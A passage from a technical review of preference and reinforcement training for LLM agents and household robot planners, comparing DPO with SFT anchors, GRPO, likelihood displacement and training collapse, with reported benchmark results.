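The strength of the anchor does not explain the difference. For a 25-token action at the start of training, DeLoop's SFT term makes the weight on the preferred action 2.6 times the weight on the rejected one. In Agentic-DPO the ratio is 626 if the SFT term sums log-probabilities over tokens, as the paper's formula does, and still 26 if the code averages them. The much stronger anchor was the one that helped. (For chat models, Yuan, Yu and colleagues found that 0.03 worked best out of five values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.5, which suggests that a good setting for one kind of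 data may be far off for another.)

The quality of the preferred action is a better explanation. DPO works when the preferred output is better than the rejected one, while SFT requires it to be good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that preference training can succeed even when the preferred response is weak, because the model learns from the difference between the two responses. DeLoop depends on this difference, since its recoveries are better than repeating a call, but imitating them through SFT also copies the habits of an agent that usually fails.

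Quality cannot be the whole explanation, though. Chen, Singh and colleagues also applied SFT to runs that had solved their tasks. The resulting agent looped in 42.7% of runs and completed 21.3% of tasks, no better than after SFT on the recoveries. The goal of the training probably matters too. If a context has only one correct action, raising that action's probability close to 1 leaves almost no probability for mistakes. But an agent can escape a loop in many ways, and making one of them more likely in one context does little to prevent repeats in others.

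The measures also favour different methods. Chen and Yuille describe their tool-use test as exact matching on single turns, which rewards imitation of the expert. A loop rate rewards avoiding loops, even by finishing early. But the SFT term also lowered DeLoop's task completion by 4.6 points, about 14 tasks out of 300, so the different measures don't fully explain the conflict.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. A cleaner test would collect an expert's action for each context where an agent loops, then train with and without an SFT term on both the expert's actions and the agent's own recoveries.

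### Planners that keep an SFT term

Evidence from household planners is closer to the embodied case. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PGPO*, trained agents to write a short plan in pseudocode before acting. They compared whole trajectories, usually preferring the expert's, as well as continuations after the expert's first step. They added an SFT term because the log-probability of preferred trajectories can fall under DPO, and tested the term's effect separately with Llama-2-7B.

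| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.4 | 76.9 | 72.2 | 43.0 |
| Without SFT term | 69.3 | 68.7 | 64.8 | 35.0 |

The figures are average rewards out of 100, and TextCraft is a game about crafting items. Removing the SFT term hurt more than any other change the researchers tried. Before preference training, the SFT model scored 65.0 in familiar ALFWorld rooms and 70.1 in new ones. Preference training without the SFT term raised the score in familiar rooms, but in new ones the agent completed two fewer tasks than before.

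This result supports the pattern in Agentic-DPO, since an expert wrote most of the preferred trajectories, but training without an anchor did much less damage here. Cao and colleagues don't report log-probabilities, so displacement is again a plausible but unmeasured cause.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, trained a planner that writes up to three versions of a plan, each more detailed than the last, for another model to carry out. Their loss adds an SFT term with weight 1 to DPO with $\beta=0.1$. They chose this loss because many of their pairs differ in the number of versions and hence in length, and DPO can favour long outputs.

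They did not separately test the SFT term used during preference training. The row labelled "w/o sft" in their results is for a run without the warm-up. In that run, success in familiar ALFWorld rooms fell from 54.3% to 25.5%, about the same as for an agent with no plan at all (25.0%). Skipping DPO lowered success much less, to 48.8%. As in Agentic-DPO, the SFT term did not make up for a missing warm-up.

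Demonstrations from the agent's own search can also matter more than preferences. In Xu and colleagues' visual household planner, removing DPO left success unchanged, but success fell from 87% to 53% when SFT used only expert data, without the successful runs that the search had found. Those runs had passed the simulator's check, unlike most of DeLoop's recoveries, and they covered situations the agent had reached itself.

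### Applying the results to embodied agents

Most of this evidence comes from agents that call tools, browse websites or solve programming tasks. The two planners that keep an SFT term used the text version of ALFWorld, a household benchmark, and nobody has tested an SFT term on pairs like SafeBranch's. The need for a warm-up should carry over to robots, because their planners also have to produce commands that a parser accepts.

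Safety pairs such as the running fan resemble expert actions more than they resemble DeLoop's recoveries. Turning the fan off is the right action in that context, and the robot should do it every time. SafeBranch also checks its preferred actions before training, although it uses SFT only as a warm-up. It is therefore worth trying an SFT term there and plotting the probability of wiping the fan separately, in case that rises too.

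When a preference pair only marks a mistake, the preferred action isn't necessarily one to imitate. If a robot keeps opening an empty cupboard and then wanders to the sink, going to the sink is better than opening the cupboard again, but it isn't a good action to copy. With a mixed dataset, developers could apply the SFT term only to pairs with a verified preferred action and use plain DPO for the rest. None of these papers tests this approach.

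DeLoop's rule for finding repeats will not work unchanged on a physical robot, because two camera images are never identical and a failed grasp may succeed when tried again. DeLoop also reduced repeats that returned new information, from 10.6% of steps to 5.8%. In a robot, a similar reduction could mean giving up on a grasp too soon.

Some evidence suggests that training against loops helps with household tasks. Chen, Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B only on CodeGym pairs, without an SFT term, and its success rate in ALFWorld rose from 33.6% to 42.5%. When they trained Qwen3-8B on data that included some household pairs, loops halved but success rose only from 37.3% to 38.1%.

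Ending a task too early is a greater risk in a house than in a programming exercise. SafeBranch's robot, for example, left the tap running. Anyone who trains a robot not to repeat actions should therefore check whether it declares tasks done too soon more often after training than before.

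## Whether online reinforcement learning avoids the failure

DPO can move probability to a bad action that appears in no training pair, and the loss does not penalise this. In online reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train many agents, the agent attempts tasks throughout training and receives rewards for its actions. If a bad action becomes common, it soon appears in those attempts. This corrects some of the errors that DPO misses, but correct actions can still lose probability, and some training runs collapse completely.

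### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used online method. For each task, the current policy makes several attempts, and a program or a judge gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$. The attempt's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the log-probability of attempts with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one batch of attempts can move a token's probability, and many versions add a KL penalty. PPO uses a second network to estimate how good an attempt is, whereas GRPO uses the group's average.

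Suppose a robot tries the fan task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The two positive advantages and the six negative advantages both total 3.46 in magnitude.

### What GRPO shares with DPO

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO is a form of preference optimisation between a group of correct outputs and a group of incorrect ones, as Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) writes the objective for one task as

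$$s\,\big(\bar\rho^{\,+}-\bar\rho^{\,-}\big)$$

where $\bar\rho^{\,+}$ and $\bar\rho^{\,-}$ are the average clipped ratios of new to old probability for the correct and incorrect outputs. If a group has one success and one failure, the first update moves along $g^+-g^-$, exactly as in DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes research in which groups of two did as well as groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks, and attributes this to the contrast GRPO shares with DPO.

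GRPO shares DPO's weakness. For each of a set of maths problems, Deng, Ren and colleagues sampled eight answers, applied one GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers. Some correct answers barely gained probability, and others lost it. Most of these gained far more when the update no longer penalised incorrect answers. The researchers named the effect lazy likelihood displacement (LLD). The term is broader than Razin and colleagues' likelihood displacement because it also covers correct answers that gain too little probability.

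Removing all the pushes against incorrect answers is a poor remedy, however, because it lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five maths benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. Removing the pushes only for tokens that resemble correct reasoning raised the average from 41.1% to 41.9%, but most of that gain came from one extra problem out of 30 on a single benchmark.

### What fresh attempts change

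The earlier model with a two-dimensional hidden state shows why online training has an advantage. Its preferred, rejected and third outputs have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose only the preferred output earns a reward, and GRPO uses groups of two. The table gives the changes in log-probability for a very small step.

| Group | Preferred | Rejected | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred and rejected | −0.8 | −4.8 | +3.2 |
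| Preferred and third | +7.2 | +11.2 | −12.8 |
| Average over mixed groups | +4.5 | +5.9 | −7.5 |

Training with DPO on a single pair repeats the first row indefinitely. GRPO also samples the third output, twice as often as the rejected one, and its average step raises the preferred output's probability. The rejected output also gains probability at first, but it then appears in more groups, so GRPO pushes its probability down more often. A small step averaged over enough groups raises the total probability of success on that task, although an individual correct output may still lose probability to other correct ones.

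This correction needs groups with mixed results. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the group size needed depends on the task's difficulty. A planner that turns the fan off 9% of the time, like policy B in the first fan example, will do so at least once in 53% of groups of eight. If it does so only 0.1% of the time, that falls to 0.8% of groups, so a warm-up on demonstrations matters here as well.

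Training can also eliminate the reward differences that GRPO learns from. In *CIGPO* (2026), a GRPO agent that answered questions from documents began to write malformed text. By step 200, every attempt in every group received the minimum reward of −2, so the policy loss was zero and the agent could not recover. Adding rewards for useful evidence at intermediate turns kept some variation in reward within groups and eased the problem.

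### Collapse in search agents

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent writes a query, reads the retrieved passages, may search again and then answers. Only the final answer earns a reward. A correct trajectory with actions $y_0,\dots,y_T$ in contexts $h_0,\dots,h_T$ shows LLD if

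$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big[\log\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid h_t)-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid h_t)\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, zero or a negative number. In their main example, training went through three stages:

1. **Stagnation:** rewards rose, but the log-probability of correct responses stayed almost flat.
2. **Steady decay, from about step 60 to 120:** the log-probability fell slowly while rewards kept rising and gradients remained stable.
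3. **Acceleration, after step 120:** the log-probability dropped sharply, gradients surged, rewards fell and the run collapsed.

Between steps 120 and 140, a single GRPO update lowered the average log-probability of the correct responses for more than half the questions tested. This test followed the same responses before and after the update, which rules out the possibility that the curve falls only because the agent has found more varied correct answers. That could happen if each point on the curve uses newly sampled responses. Response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed before the collapse, so longer attempts do not explain it.

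The likely cause is the credit problem that also affects DPO on whole trajectories. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt. GRPO made that good search less likely, along with the wrong answer that followed. Improbable wrong responses also produce larger gradients, so the harmful updates grow larger as the agent's confidence falls, which Deng, Li and colleagues call a death spiral.

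Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty for actions in attempts with zero or positive advantage. Let $d_k$ be the fall in token $k$'s log-probability since the agent produced the attempt, with a negative value for a rise. The penalty for one action is

$$\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_k d_k>0\Big]\sum_k\max(0,d_k)$$

averaged over tokens and multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. If two tokens fall by 0.3 and 0.1 while a third rises by 0.1, the action has lost probability overall and the sum is 0.4. If the third rises by 0.5 instead, there is no penalty. This resembles the floor in DPO-Positive, except that the floor is the policy that produced the latest attempts, not a fixed reference model.

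Without the penalty, a three-billion-parameter model collapsed at around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. The next table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question sets. The GRPO and PPO figures come from earlier work, and the GRPO figures are from the best checkpoint before collapse.

| Qwen2.5 model | GRPO | PPO | GRPO with LLDS |
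|---|---|---|---|
| 3B Base | 31.2 | 30.3 | 36.0 |
| 3B Instruct | 33.6 | 32.5 | 44.1 |
| 7B Base | 35.0 | 43.1 | 48.0 |
| 7B Instruct | 39.6 | 38.5 | 48.3 |

A variant that weakens the penalty on final answers, to encourage more searching, brought the 3B Base model to 44.0%. The paper reports this as a 45.2% improvement, which matches a baseline of 30.3%, the score of a GRPO model trained on only one of the two datasets. Against 31.2%, the improvement is 41%, and much of it probably comes from the extra searches.

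The success of LLDS is good, though not conclusive, evidence that falling probabilities contribute to the collapse. The penalty also restrains updates in general, which could stabilise training by itself. Testing a penalty of similar strength on both rises and falls in probability would help separate the two effects. PPO also lowers the probability of failed attempts, but it was comparatively stable in this setting, so lowering them does not by itself make collapse inevitable.

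Other researchers emphasise different causes. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists numerical instability, unfamiliar text from tools and sparse rewards as causes, and warns that LLDS may limit exploration. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) found that a maths agent's tool calls failed more often as training went on, although it used tools about as often as before. The agent's incorrect attempts contained more tool calls than its correct ones, so tool use would receive more of the negative pushes.

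In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), reinforcement learning shifted probability to malformed sequences of control tokens, until one model mostly opened a tool call and immediately ended it. SFT on tool-use examples beforehand made that model's training stable. Another model still collapsed occasionally after SFT, though it performed much better before collapsing.

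### GRPO and Agentic-DPO on the same models

*Agentic-DPO* also provides a direct comparison with GRPO. The table gives percentage success rates on the retail part of τ-bench, with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Model | SFT | GRPO | Agentic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 18.0 ± 2.0 | 32.1 ± 1.9 | 35.2 ± 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.4 ± 2.1 | 35.4 ± 1.8 | 38.5 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.7 ± 2.2 | 40.0 ± 2.5 | 41.4 ± 3.5 |

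For the largest model, the difference is well within the variation between seeds. But each GRPO step took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 1.6 times for an Agentic-DPO step. GRPO needs new conversations with the simulated customer for every update, while Agentic-DPO samples single actions and never carries them out. The ratio of total training times also depends on the number of steps in each run.

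On StableToolBench, Agentic-DPO beat GRPO by about five points at every size. Chen and Yuille attribute GRPO's weaker result there to groups with identical scores. They used groups of four, and if every attempt has an 85% chance of success, all four attempts will have the same outcome in 52% of groups.

The comparison favours Agentic-DPO in one respect, because expert trajectories were available and covered the kinds of decision tested. An offline method cannot learn from situations that arise only through the agent's own mistakes. Where attempts take little time and computation, online training can reach very high scores. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 95.0% success in ALFWorld for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters using eight attempts per group, and 97.7% using 16. But online training does not always do better in ALFWorld.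 TCPO, which learns from stored attempts, beat PPO in the visual version.

### Online training for embodied planners

In *Replan for Error Recovery*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter planner to recover from mistakes such as putting an object in the wrong place. After SFT, they trained it further in a simulator that could restart from saved error states. A checker scored each turn by the change in task progress minus penalties for errors. The method compares actions only with others of the same type, so it does not compare picking up an object with moving the arm out of the camera's view. The table gives results in per cent from 1,503 starting states in new tasks, a third of them error states.

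| Training | Completed | Completed without error | Induced error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.0 | 10.6 | 42.5 |
| GRPO, whole attempts | 13.9 | 9.5 | 49.7 |
| GRPO, separate turns | 31.8 | 8.9 | 59.3 |
| Full method | 34.1 | 20.9 | 65.5 |
| Full method without error penalties | 32.0 | 2.8 | 57.1 |

The planner completed fewer tasks after GRPO on whole attempts than after SFT. This is consistent with GRPO penalising good actions in failed attempts, but success rates alone cannot confirm that displacement was responsible. A separate problem is that fresh attempts expose a bad action only if the reward accounts for it. In the last row, where the reward did not penalise errors, the planner completed many more tasks than after SFT but made mistakes in almost all of them.

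The gains carried over to a physical robot arm without further training, in ten trials per task. When the arm blocked the camera, the fully trained planner moved the arm away 78.7% of the time, while the SFT planner never did.

A planner that writes its whole plan in advance can train online without a robot or a physics simulator. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a formal verifier to check each plan against the rules of the task. From lowest to highest, the reward ranks malformed plans, safety violations, actions that are impossible at that point, unfinished tasks and successes. On 50 block-stacking problems, Mistral-7B's success rate rose from 0% to 66% after SFT and to 82% after GRPO, while safety violations fell from 10% after SFT to 4% after GRPO. GRPO used problems that SFT had not, so some of the gain may come from the additional data.

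In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on 200 prompts. GRPO raised three models' success rates from 59–67% to 70.5–76%. Safety violations were already at or below 1% after SFT, so most of the improvement came from fewer impossible actions. On a physical arm, the GRPO planner completed 14 of 30 trials and the SFT planner 13. The verifier accepted 19 of the GRPO planner's plans and 17 of the SFT planner's. The accepted plans that failed did so because of imprecise movements or stacks beyond the arm's reach, which planner training cannot fix.

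### The cost of real attempts

Training in *SLoSa* ran for 500 steps, with four prompts per step and four plans per prompt, for a total of 8,000 plans. If a robot needed two minutes to carry out each plan, it would need 267 hours for all of them, not counting the time to reset the scene. If 10% of the plans broke a safety rule, as in *SafeGen-LLM* after SFT, the robot would carry out 800 unsafe plans. When Fan, Xu and colleagues ran one unsafe plan on a desktop arm, the blocks collided. In a kitchen, an unsafe plan might leave a wet cloth on a running fan.

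A verifier or simulator avoids this danger but covers only the hazards its designers included. Xu, Fan and colleagues note that their evaluation leaves out perception errors, movement failures and physical risks missing from the formal model.

### Which to choose

Online training is the better choice when attempts are safe and use few resources, the simulator can restart from error states, and the reward accounts for dangerous actions as well as task success. SFT should come first so that the planner already succeeds sometimes. If tasks take many steps, rewards for individual turns are preferable to one reward for the whole attempt. The case for online training is strongest when the agent's own mistakes lead to situations that the demonstrations never cover.

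DPO suits agents whose attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous, if someone can supply a checked action for the context of each mistake. It also suits tasks in which the agent almost never succeeds, because a preference pair can include a correct action that a group of the agent's own attempts would lack. With good expert data, DPO can match GRPO while using much less compute per step.

Someone who chooses GRPO should still track the log-probability of a fixed set of correct actions, the share of unanimous groups, and the share of malformed outputs. In the search agents, probabilities began to fall about 60 steps before the collapse accelerated, while rewards were still rising.
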